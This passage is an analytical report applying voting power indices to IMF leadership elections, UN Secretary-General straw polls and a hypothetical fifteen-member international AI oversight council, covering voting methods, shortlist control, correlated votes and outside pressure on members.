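| Borda count | 0.681 | 0.597 | 0.361 |

Plurality helps the largest group because the other two often split their votes. Under the Borda count, voting power follows the number of votes most closely, since every vote adds points even when it can't complete a majority, and is also most sensitive to small changes in that number. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021), in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power*, note that three voters choosing among three candidates can have only six structurally different distributions of votes under plurality, but 51 under a Borda count. If a weighted AI council used a Borda count, its members would therefore find it harder to treat a few extra votes for one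 power as a harmless concession.

### Choosing the IMF's Managing Director

The IMF's Executive Board can choose a Managing Director from a shortlist of three "by a majority of the votes cast". If the votes split 40, 31 and 29, that rule does not determine the winner. Kurz and colleagues asked the IMF what the phrase meant but received no clarification, so they tested plurality, plurality with a runoff and pairwise majority. They did not calculate Borda scores for the IMF.

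With 24 directors and three candidates, there are more than 4.7 × 10¹⁸ combinations of rankings, too many to check, so they estimated the scores by simulation. The United States and China, with 16.47% and 6.07% of the votes, scored as follows:

| Method | United States, independent rankings | China, independent rankings | United States, similar rankings | China, similar rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
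| Plurality | 0.703 | 0.197 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0.665 | 0.221 | 0.362 | 0.123 |
| Pairwise majority | 0.679 | 0.214 | 0.365 | 0.121 |

The last two columns come from a version that generalises the Shapley–Shubik index and makes directors' rankings more alike. This roughly halves every score, because one director rarely changes the result when many others agree. The best method for the United States changes from plurality to pairwise majority, but China still does best with a runoff. An American negotiator should therefore be cautious about insisting on plurality, while a Chinese negotiator can be more confident in favouring a runoff.

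For 20 of the 24 directors, the choice of voting method made more difference than the IMF's last major redistribution of votes, which took effect in 2016. China was an exception. The redistribution raised its score under plurality from 0.122 to 0.197, while the American score barely changed.

*Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director* (Mayer and Napel, 2020) measures how well each director's preferences are met as well as its influence, because the two can differ. The paper's main score gives a director 1 if its first choice wins, 1/2 if its second choice wins and 0 if its last choice wins. Of the three voting methods, plurality gives the United States its highest score and each of the other 23 directors its lowest.

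| Method | US score | US first choice wins | US last choice wins | Chinese score | Chinese first choice wins | Chinese last choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.823 | 76.4% | 11.8% | 0.579 | 43.8% | 28.1% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0.799 | 72.0% | 12.3% | 0.591 | 43.6% | 25.5% |
| Pairwise majority | 0.811 | 71.1% | 8.9% | 0.589 | 42.8% | 25.0% |

The last-choice figures are calculated from the other two. If only the first choice counts, plurality is slightly better for every director, including China's. The United States and the others disagree because of the risk of a bad result. Plurality raises China's chance of getting its last choice by about three percentage points, which would matter a great deal if that candidate were likely to treat Chinese data centres unfairly.

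In a council with equal votes, members have less reason to disagree about the method. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025) prove in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings* that if all members have the same number of votes and none is expected to have unusual preferences, plurality gives each member the best chance of getting its first choice, and a Borda count gives each the best average result. The September draft's council would meet the equal-votes condition, but only if its members did not form blocs.

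### Three candidates for fifteen seats

In the 5–4–6 council, suppose the US bloc's favourite is X, the Chinese bloc's is Y, and Z is a compromise candidate:

| Members | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bloc | 5 | X | Z | Y |
| One unaligned member | 1 | X | Z | Y |
| Chinese bloc | 4 | Y | Z | X |
| One unaligned member | 1 | Y | Z | X |
| Four unaligned members | 4 | Z | Y | X |

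X wins under plurality with six votes, against five for Y and four for Z. With a runoff, Z drops out and its four supporters move to Y, who beats X by nine to six. Neither winner has ten votes. Z would beat either of them head to head, X by nine to six and Y by ten to five. Z would also win a Borda count with 19 points, against 14 for Y and 12 for X.

X's victory would count as capture. In a yes-or-no vote requiring ten votes, the US bloc would need five of the six unaligned members to install X over Chinese opposition. Under plurality it would need only one, because the other nine votes are split. A treaty that required two-thirds for an appointment but let a plurality ballot settle contested elections would lose most of the protection the two-thirds rule was meant to provide.

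The treaty could instead require a ballot to choose one candidate, then a second vote in which the winner needs ten votes to be confirmed. The standard indices apply to the second vote, but the ballot may choose a candidate who can't get ten votes. With fifteen votes and three candidates, a plurality winner must have at least six first-choice votes, since five each would be a tie. Those six supporters can block either of the other candidates, but they need four more votes to appoint their own.

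Z is the only candidate whom no member ranks last. If each member voted to confirm either of its top two choices, Z would get all fifteen votes, Y nine and X six. Z is therefore the only candidate the council could comfortably confirm, but Z would lose under both plurality and the runoff because Z has the fewest first choices.

The calculation of influence can be done exactly for this council. The first two rows of the next table use the method of Kurz and colleagues, with each bloc voting as a unit and any tie going to the candidate listed first:

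| Type of vote | US bloc | Chinese bloc | Each unaligned member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, plurality | 0.726 | 0.369 | 0.159 |
| Two candidates, simple majority | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0.156 |
| One candidate, yes or no, ten votes needed | 0.539 | 0.445 | 0.055 |

In a plurality ballot, the US bloc has about twice the Chinese bloc's influence. In a ten-vote confirmation, it has only about a fifth more, because the Chinese bloc can block a candidate with the help of two unaligned members. China therefore has good reason to demand a confirmation vote. If the unaligned members want only influence, they have reason to prefer the plurality ballot, which gives each of them nearly three times as much.

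All these figures assume honest voting. If the US bloc expected Y to win a runoff, it could vote for Z in the first round. Z would then win at once with nine votes, a result the US bloc would prefer to Y winning. Hörner and colleagues found that their conclusions about which method suits which voter changed relatively little when they allowed for such tactics. This gives some support to the averages but doesn't help predict a particular election.

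### Before the ballot

The rules on who may stand can decide an election before anyone votes. If only the United States and China could nominate candidates, Z might never appear, and the council would have to choose between X and Y. At the IMF, any governor or executive director can nominate someone, but when Mayer and Napel wrote in 2020, every Managing Director had been a European chosen informally with the United States. The IMF also had to remove its age limit for the post to appoint Kristalina Georgieva in 2019, so eligibility rules need as much attention as nomination rules.

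Hörner and colleagues point out that a single consensus candidate has always emerged at the IMF before the board officially shortlisted and rejected any rivals. Mayer and Napel suspect that such a candidate has won an informal vote. Outsiders can't tell from the official record whether that is right, as with the OPCW's unanimous decisions.

The contest to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General shows this stage more clearly, though most of the evidence comes from leaks and anonymous diplomats. A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member before the General Assembly votes on the appointment. The council first holds straw polls, in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". According to Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026), the council devised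 these polls in the early 1980s, after vetoes deadlocked a contest between two candidates.

In the sixth poll, on 16 October 2026, the permanent members used coloured ballots for the first time in the contest, so a "discourage" vote from one of them signalled a possible veto. All seven candidates received at least one such vote. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with nine "encourage" votes, which would have been enough to win if there were no veto, but two permanent members opposed her. KSAT's *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported that the American and Russian ambassadors did not rule out new candidates.

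By the tenth poll, on 30 November, Grynspan had eleven votes in favour and four against, two of them still from permanent members, according to leaked results in Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Eleven votes would have been enough to appoint her under the September draft, which requires ten votes and has no vetoes.

*UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026) reports that, after that poll, the American ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside". A candidate who withdraws after such a signal never reaches a formal vote, so counting only the vetoes cast would understate the power to block. A permanent member may also be bluffing when it marks "discourage", either to extract a promise or to make room for a new candidate, and may later accept the person it had opposed.

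An AI council without vetoes could hold similar polls, but one power's opposition would matter less. In the 5–4–6 council, a warning from the Chinese bloc would be credible only if two unaligned members were likely to join it. Secret ballots would make it hard to judge whether they would, while published ballots would show a future director who had voted against the appointment.

### The shortlist as a first-stage game

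To include a shortlist in the calculation, one can treat the selection as two games and begin with the second. The first step is to list every shortlist that the rules allow and find the winner each would produce. The choice of shortlist then becomes a choice among those winners. With the same fifteen rankings as before, and members voting honestly in the final ballot, the possible results are:

| Names on the shortlist | Most votes wins | Ten votes needed |
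|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | X, by 6 to 5 and 4 | Nobody |
| X and Y | Y, by 9 to 6 | Nobody |
| X and Z | Z, by 9 to 6 | Nobody |
| Y and Z | Z, by 10 to 5 | Z |

If the candidate with the most votes wins, whichever group controls the shortlist can get its favourite elected. The US bloc would put all three names forward and elect X. The Chinese bloc would leave out Z and elect Y, although it has only four votes of its own. Z's supporters would leave out either X or Y and elect Z. Each member's ranking and number of votes are the same in every case.

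A ten-vote requirement limits this control but makes a vacancy possible. Only the shortlist of Y and Z produces a director, unless some members change their votes. A state that wanted to keep the office empty could therefore shortlist X and Y, the two candidates with the most first-choice votes, and claim to have respected the council's wishes.

This example was chosen to make the effect clear, so it is worth checking how often control of a shortlist matters when rankings are random. Suppose a council chair has no vote but knows everyone's rankings and chooses which two of three candidates will face each other in a simple-majority ballot. The chair's favourite wins if it can beat at least one of the other two:

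| Position in the 5–4–6 council | Chance that its first choice wins |
|---|---|
| US bloc, five votes in a three-way plurality ballot | 79% |
| Chair with no vote who chooses two of the three names | 69% |
| Chinese bloc, four votes in a three-way plurality ballot | 54% |
| One unaligned member in a three-way plurality ballot | 41% |
| Outsider with no vote and no control of the shortlist | 33% |

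Choosing the shortlist helps the chair more than four votes help the Chinese bloc. The 69% is an upper estimate, because a real chair would know the rankings less well and members might vote tactically. However, a chair choosing from more than three names would often have more ways to find a beatable opponent.

If the council chooses the shortlist by vote, the first stage has its own power indices. Members who look ahead will vote for the list that leads to the director they prefer. With the rankings in the example, a majority would favour a list that leads to Z's election, because Z beats both X and Y. This vote would therefore remove the advantage that either bloc had when it controlled the list.

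Adopting a shortlist may take fewer votes than appointing the director. If it counts as one of the September draft's "other decisions", it needs only eight votes, while the appointment needs ten. The US bloc could then adopt a list with the support of three unaligned members, and the Chinese bloc would need four of them to block it. The Chinese bloc needs only two partners to block an appointment, but its preferred candidate may already be off the list by then. Blocking would leave the post vacant without bringing that candidate back.

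A calculation confined to the final shortlist can't detect this. Hörner and colleagues give the example of a largest shareholder whose favourite always gets a place on the list. That privilege doesn't affect any voter's measured success among the shortlisted candidates, though it may greatly affect success among all the original candidates. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by letting any member nominate and by requiring ten votes to exclude a nominee, the same number needed to appoint a director. Neither the US nor the Chinese bloc could then exclude a nominee without the support of several unaligned members, but the final ballot might have so many candidates that the choice of voting method would matter even more.

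## Checking the results against how states vote

The Banzhaf measure assumes that every other member is equally likely to vote yes or no and that members' votes are unrelated, as if each member tossed a fair coin. Governments don't vote like that. The General Assembly approved its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, and coin tosses would produce a majority that large about once in 10³² votes.

Critics and defenders of the indices agree that states don't vote at random, but they disagree about how much this matters. The answer depends on what the indices are used for.

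### A test on real elections

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, used election results to test the assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. If they did, larger electorates would have closer results in percentage terms, because more of the random differences would cancel out. The typical margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, as Penrose's square-root rule requires, so a state with four times as many voters would have margins half as wide.

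The researchers took the margins in the fifty US states in every presidential election from 1960 to 2000 and fitted this curve:

Margin = c × (number of voters)^α

Here c is a constant. Coin tossing implies an α of −0.5, while an α of 0 would mean that margins didn't depend on state size. The best fit was −0.16. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. California's typical margin would be about 16% of Vermont's under coin tossing, but it is about 56% under the fitted curve.

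Contested elections for the US House, the US Senate and state legislatures gave similar results, as did European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case, α was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

Gelman and colleagues attribute this to swings that affect many voters at once, such as a reaction to a recession or a scandal. To check, they removed these swings from the presidential data by adjusting each year's results to make the national vote even and building imaginary states from randomly shuffled congressional districts. The best-fitting α was then −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts.

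They conclude that giving each state or country votes in proportion to its population is roughly fair to individual voters. Their data fit a slightly different rule, in which votes are proportional to population to the power of 0.9. Under that rule China would have about 3.5 times as many votes as the United States, while Penrose's rule would give it twice the voting power.

The results are strong evidence against the square-root rule. They are weaker evidence about a council, because millions of citizens choosing between two parties may behave very differently from fifteen governments choosing a director. But shared swings could affect a council too. For example, many governments might turn at once against a director who leaked a confidential inspection report.

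### Preferences, agendas and prediction

In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object that the indices either ignore governments' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable results. They also argue that no index can represent the strategic effects of a legislative procedure, especially when agenda-setting power moves from one institution to another. A companion article, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, adds that the results depend on how researchers divide the possible outcomes before treating them as equally likely.

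The economist Max Albert went further. Albert (2003), in *The Voting Power Approach*, argued that the theory of power indices makes no testable predictions and that political scientists can safely ignore it. He also questioned the decision to treat every pattern of yes and no votes as equally likely, since one could instead treat every number of yes votes as equally likely. For the fifteen-seat council under the ten-vote rule, this would change the results considerably:

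| Result | Every pattern equally likely | Every number of yes votes equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | 0.151 | 0.375 |
| Chance that a given member's vote decides the outcome | 0.122 | 0.067 |
| Chance that a motion that passed would have failed without a given member | 0.405 | 0.111 |

The last column uses the assumption behind the Shapley–Shubik index, so choosing between the two indices partly means choosing which events to treat as equally likely.

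Several defenders of the indices replied to Albert in 2003. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, say that the Banzhaf measure is meant to describe only the power a member gets from the voting rule itself. The designers of the EU's voting system could give France and Italy equal votes but not equal influence in practice. Judging the power those votes confer requires setting aside what the two governments currently want.

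Felsenthal and Machover also reject Albert's alternative. With twenty voters, it would make a unanimous yes as likely as a ten–ten split, although a unanimous yes can happen in only one way and a ten–ten split in 184,756. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would be unwise to offer the same odds on both. This is a good defence of the coin-toss assumption as a starting point, but it applies only when nothing is known about the voters, and anyone forecasting a vote between American and Chinese candidates would know a great deal about them.

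They also dispute the claim about prediction. In 2001, they had calculated that the rule planned for an EU of 27 members would greatly reduce the chance of a proposal passing, and predicted that the Council would struggle to make decisions unless it lowered the threshold. This prediction is testable but hard to test cleanly, because governments usually draft proposals that they expect to pass. A council could therefore approve most of what it votes on even if few of the possible coalitions win.

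Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, points out that some results, such as Luxembourg's lack of power in 1958, follow from arithmetic and need no assumption about probabilities. He found another case at the IMF, where eight countries together elected one executive director. Spain, Mexico and Venezuela each had more than 26,000 votes, and any two of them had a majority. The five Central American members had only 9,301 votes in total, too few to give any one of the three a majority, so they could never affect the result.

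Leech also explains why a treaty should not base votes on current alliances. If the EU gave France fewer votes because France often sided with Germany, the allocation would seem arbitrary and offer no guidance when a new member joined. An AI treaty that gave Britain fewer votes for siding with the United States would have the same problems, and a change of British government could make the allocation out of date.

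In his reply *The voting power approach* (2003), Christian List accepts that the theory makes no testable predictions of its own, but defends it as a theory of measurement that can support other theories. Shapley and Shubik suggested this kind of use in 1954, when they proposed comparing their index with a measure of how members actually voted. The difference would help show the effect of factions and political loyalty.

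*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* also provides some experimental evidence for the indices. Participants with blocks of votes traded support in supervised online chat rooms designed to limit other political influences. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. This supports the claim that the indices can measure the power that votes give on their own, but it is not evidence about governments, because the experiment deliberately removed the pressures that governments face.

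Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution shouldn't depend on temporary political preferences, but argue that the assumptions behind it should still be right on average. They add that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. In a model, every member can have the same chance of voting yes even if their votes are correlated.

Whether these objections matter depends on how someone uses the calculation:

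| Use | Effect of the objections |
|---|---|
| Finding vetoes, blocking minorities and members that can never decide a vote | None, because these follow from the rule alone |
| Comparing rules before anyone knows who will sit on the council | Moderate, because another assumption may change the size of the differences |
| Giving citizens of different countries equal influence | Serious, because election results contradict the square-root rule |
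| Forecasting a vote on a particular director | Serious, because preferences will largely determine the result |
| Measuring the effect of control over nominations | Serious, unless the calculation includes the nomination stage |

### When unaligned members favour one side

A simple way to test the coin-toss assumption is to change the probability of a yes vote. Suppose the US bloc in the 5–4–6 council wants to remove the director and the Chinese bloc objects. The motion needs at least five of the six unaligned members. If each independently votes yes with probability p, the chance of removal is:

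6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The first term is the chance that exactly five vote yes, and the second is the chance that all six do. When p is 0.7, they come to 0.303 and 0.118, or 0.42 in total. A Chinese-led removal needs all six to vote yes, so its chance is p⁶.

| Motion to remove the director | Unaligned votes needed | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led, ten votes needed | 5 of 6 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
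| Chinese-led, ten votes needed | 6 of 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| US-led, eight votes needed | 3 of 6 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| US-led, eleven votes needed | 6 of 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Persuasion or pressure can therefore matter more than changing the voting rule. If the United States raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, this would help a US-led removal succeed as much as replacing the two-thirds rule with a simple majority. If negotiators tried to protect the director by requiring eleven votes for removal, raising p to 0.7 would cancel the extra protection. Only a threshold of twelve votes or more, or a veto, would make a US-led removal impossible without votes from the Chinese bloc.

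The comparison between the two powers also depends on p. A US-led removal is seven times as likely to succeed as a Chinese-led one when p is 0.5, but only two and a half times as likely when p is 0.8. The rule therefore makes American capture seven times as likely as Chinese capture only if the unaligned members have no preference.

Pressure on a few members can have a similar effect. If the United States were certain of three of the six unaligned votes and the other three were cast at random, a US-led removal would succeed half the time. If it were certain of only one and the other five were random, the removal would succeed 19% of the time.

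The US bloc's votes may be less certain than the table assumes. If each of the four American partners has a 90% chance of supporting the removal and decides independently, the chance of success when p is 0.7 falls from 0.42 to 0.31. This is because the motion fails if two or more of the partners and unaligned members combined don't support it.

### Votes that move together

In 1977, the mathematician Philip Straffin named the assumptions behind the two main indices about p, the probability that a member votes yes. The Banzhaf measure follows from independence, in which each member has its own p, and the Shapley–Shubik index follows from homogeneity, in which all members share one p that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Homogeneity makes more sense when every government is responding to the same evidence about a director.

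The next table applies this idea to the six unaligned members, with the two blocs still on opposite sides. Each unaligned member votes yes half the time on average in every row, but the members become more likely to vote alike:

| Chance that two unaligned members vote the same way | US-led removal succeeds | Chinese-led removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independence) | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.23 | 0.08 |
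| 67% (homogeneity) | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 60% row draws the shared p from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which makes values near 0.5 more likely than values near 0 or 1. A Chinese-led removal is about nine times as likely under homogeneity as under independence, although no member is more favourable to China on average. If all six vote together, the American advantage disappears, because either bloc would have enough votes with their support.

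Straffin's approach also allows separate groups. If the six came from two regions of three members each, and each region had its own p, a US-led removal would succeed 19% of the time and a Chinese-led one 6%. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) develops a more detailed version that places voters on a branching tree, where voters who are closer together tend to agree more often.

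Tran's account of technological swing states gives a reason to expect some correlation. These governments delay commitments partly because they don't know which technologies or regulations will prevail. If several waited to see which candidate was ahead, an early lead could bring in many of their votes at once.

To estimate the correlation, researchers would need a record of contested votes on similar questions. If two governments agreed in 60% of forty such votes, the standard error would be about eight percentage points, so their true rate of agreement could easily be 50%. A council that usually worked by consensus might take many years to hold even forty contested votes.

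Correlation also makes one common formula misleading. Gelman defines a voter's power as the chance of a yes result when the voter votes yes, minus the chance of a yes result when the voter votes no. This equals the Banzhaf measure when everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. Under homogeneity, however, Luxembourg would have scored 0.39 in 1958 even though it could never change the result. Its yes vote would have been a sign that the other countries were probably voting yes too. The calculation must therefore change one member's vote while leaving the others unchanged.

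### Votes that depend on policy

A spatial index assumes that members vote according to their policy positions rather than at random. Suppose the positions of the 5–4–6 council's members lie on a line, with the US bloc at one end, the Chinese bloc at the other and the unaligned members between them. When the council votes on replacing the director with a named candidate, each member supports whichever of the two is closer to its own position.

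Replacing the director with someone closer to the United States requires the votes of the ten members nearest the American end, the US bloc and five unaligned members, so the fifth unaligned member from that end decides the vote. Replacing the director with someone closer to China requires the Chinese bloc and all six unaligned members, so the unaligned member nearest the United States decides. A spatial index would give all the power to these two unaligned members and none to either bloc, whereas the Banzhaf measure is 0.539 for the US bloc and 0.055 for each unaligned member.

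That result is too extreme to take literally, since either bloc could bargain by threatening to withhold its votes, but it shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. The order of the members would also change with the policy question. If they were ordered by how strict they think inspections should be, the United States and China might both be near the lenient end. A stricter director would then need at least four of the two blocs' nine votes, while a more lenient one would need only one unaligned vote.

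A spatial calculation needs each government's position on the question, the positions of the director and the candidate, and the rules on who may propose a replacement. UN votes and speeches give only rough evidence of the governments' positions.

Economic ties are another possible source. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* describes two studies of the IMF by Aleskerov and colleagues, from 2008 and 2010. The first used regional and political ties to estimate which countries would be willing to form coalitions. In that study, the group of countries represented by the Netherlands had more power than the United States at a threshold of 85%. The second used trade between countries instead. Trade data are plentiful, but two countries that trade heavily with each other may still disagree about who should inspect their data centres.

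Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that a family of "strategic" measures, which let members act on their preferences, is a natural extension of the Banzhaf measure. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* summarises a later comparison by Napel and Widgrén, which found that strategic and standard measures gave quite similar results for the EU, provided the European Commission, which makes the proposals, had policy goals drawn from the same range as the member states'. An AI council would not meet that condition if only Washington or Beijing could nominate candidates.

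### Aid, money and the threat to leave

Even a good model of preferences leaves out some of the ways governments change one another's votes. The ten elected members of the Security Council serve two-year terms, as would the ten elected members of the fifteen-seat council. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid countries received during their terms with the aid they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% while a country was on the Security Council, and UN aid rose by 8%. The increases were larger in years with major diplomatic events and ended soon after the country left.

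*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found a similar pattern in IMF lending, using data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries were more likely to take part in an IMF programme while they held an elected seat on the Security Council, and there was some evidence that their programmes carried fewer conditions.

The timing in both studies strongly suggests that powerful states valued the elected members' votes. It doesn't show that the money changed any votes, because some recipients might have voted the same way without it. For the fifteen-seat council, the safest response is to try higher values of p for governments that depend heavily on American or Chinese finance.

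Countries can also influence senior appointments through custom instead of votes. By convention, the US Treasury nominates the IMF's First Deputy Managing Director, the organisation's second-highest post. Gita Gopinath left the post in August 2025, and the following month the IMF named Daniel Katz, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's chief of staff, to replace her, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Gita Gopinath’s departure rekindles debate about US exorbitant influence at IMF*. A major power that lost the vote on an AI body's director might accept a customary right to nominate the head of inspections instead, and a voting power index for the directorship would not measure that influence.

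A member can also use its budget contribution as leverage after losing a vote. In 2011, UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with the United States opposed. American law then required the government to stop its payments, which had supplied about 22% of UNESCO's budget. The decision stood, but the winning side lost that funding for the organisation. If an AI body divided its costs as the UN does, the United States and China could each threaten to withhold about a fifth of its income.

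Leaving would be a more serious threat, since Scher and colleagues are probably right that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. If everyone believed that China would leave rather than accept a particular director, China would have something close to a veto, even under simple majority rule. The threat would be less believable if China relied on the inspections to know what the United States was doing. A list of winning coalitions leaves out both the threat and how believable it is.

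### Signs of a misused calculation

Some mistakes are easy to spot without repeating the arithmetic:

- Someone quotes a Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index as a member's power to block, or uses it to compare one rule with another. In Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, Ireland's Banzhaf index rises when Spain and Portugal join the European Community, although its Banzhaf measure falls.
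- Someone adds up the members' scores to find the power of a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis argued that four Mediterranean countries would lose power by voting together, because their Banzhaf indices added up to about 0.32 and the bloc's was 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the Banzhaf measures gave the opposite impression, with a total of 0.325 for the separate countries and 0.355 for the bloc.
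- The analysis uses only one set of blocs, and the doubtful members all happen to be where the conclusion needs them. Moving a single member can be enough to create a veto.
- A table headed "voting power" lists only shares of the votes. The IMF itself uses the term in this way.
- A chance of capture appears as a forecast, without the value of p or any mention of correlation. The 0.11 for a US-led removal is a result for six independent coin tosses, and even a moderate change in either assumption can double it.
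- The analysis gives results to three decimal places but doesn't say whether abstentions count or what total the two-thirds is taken from.
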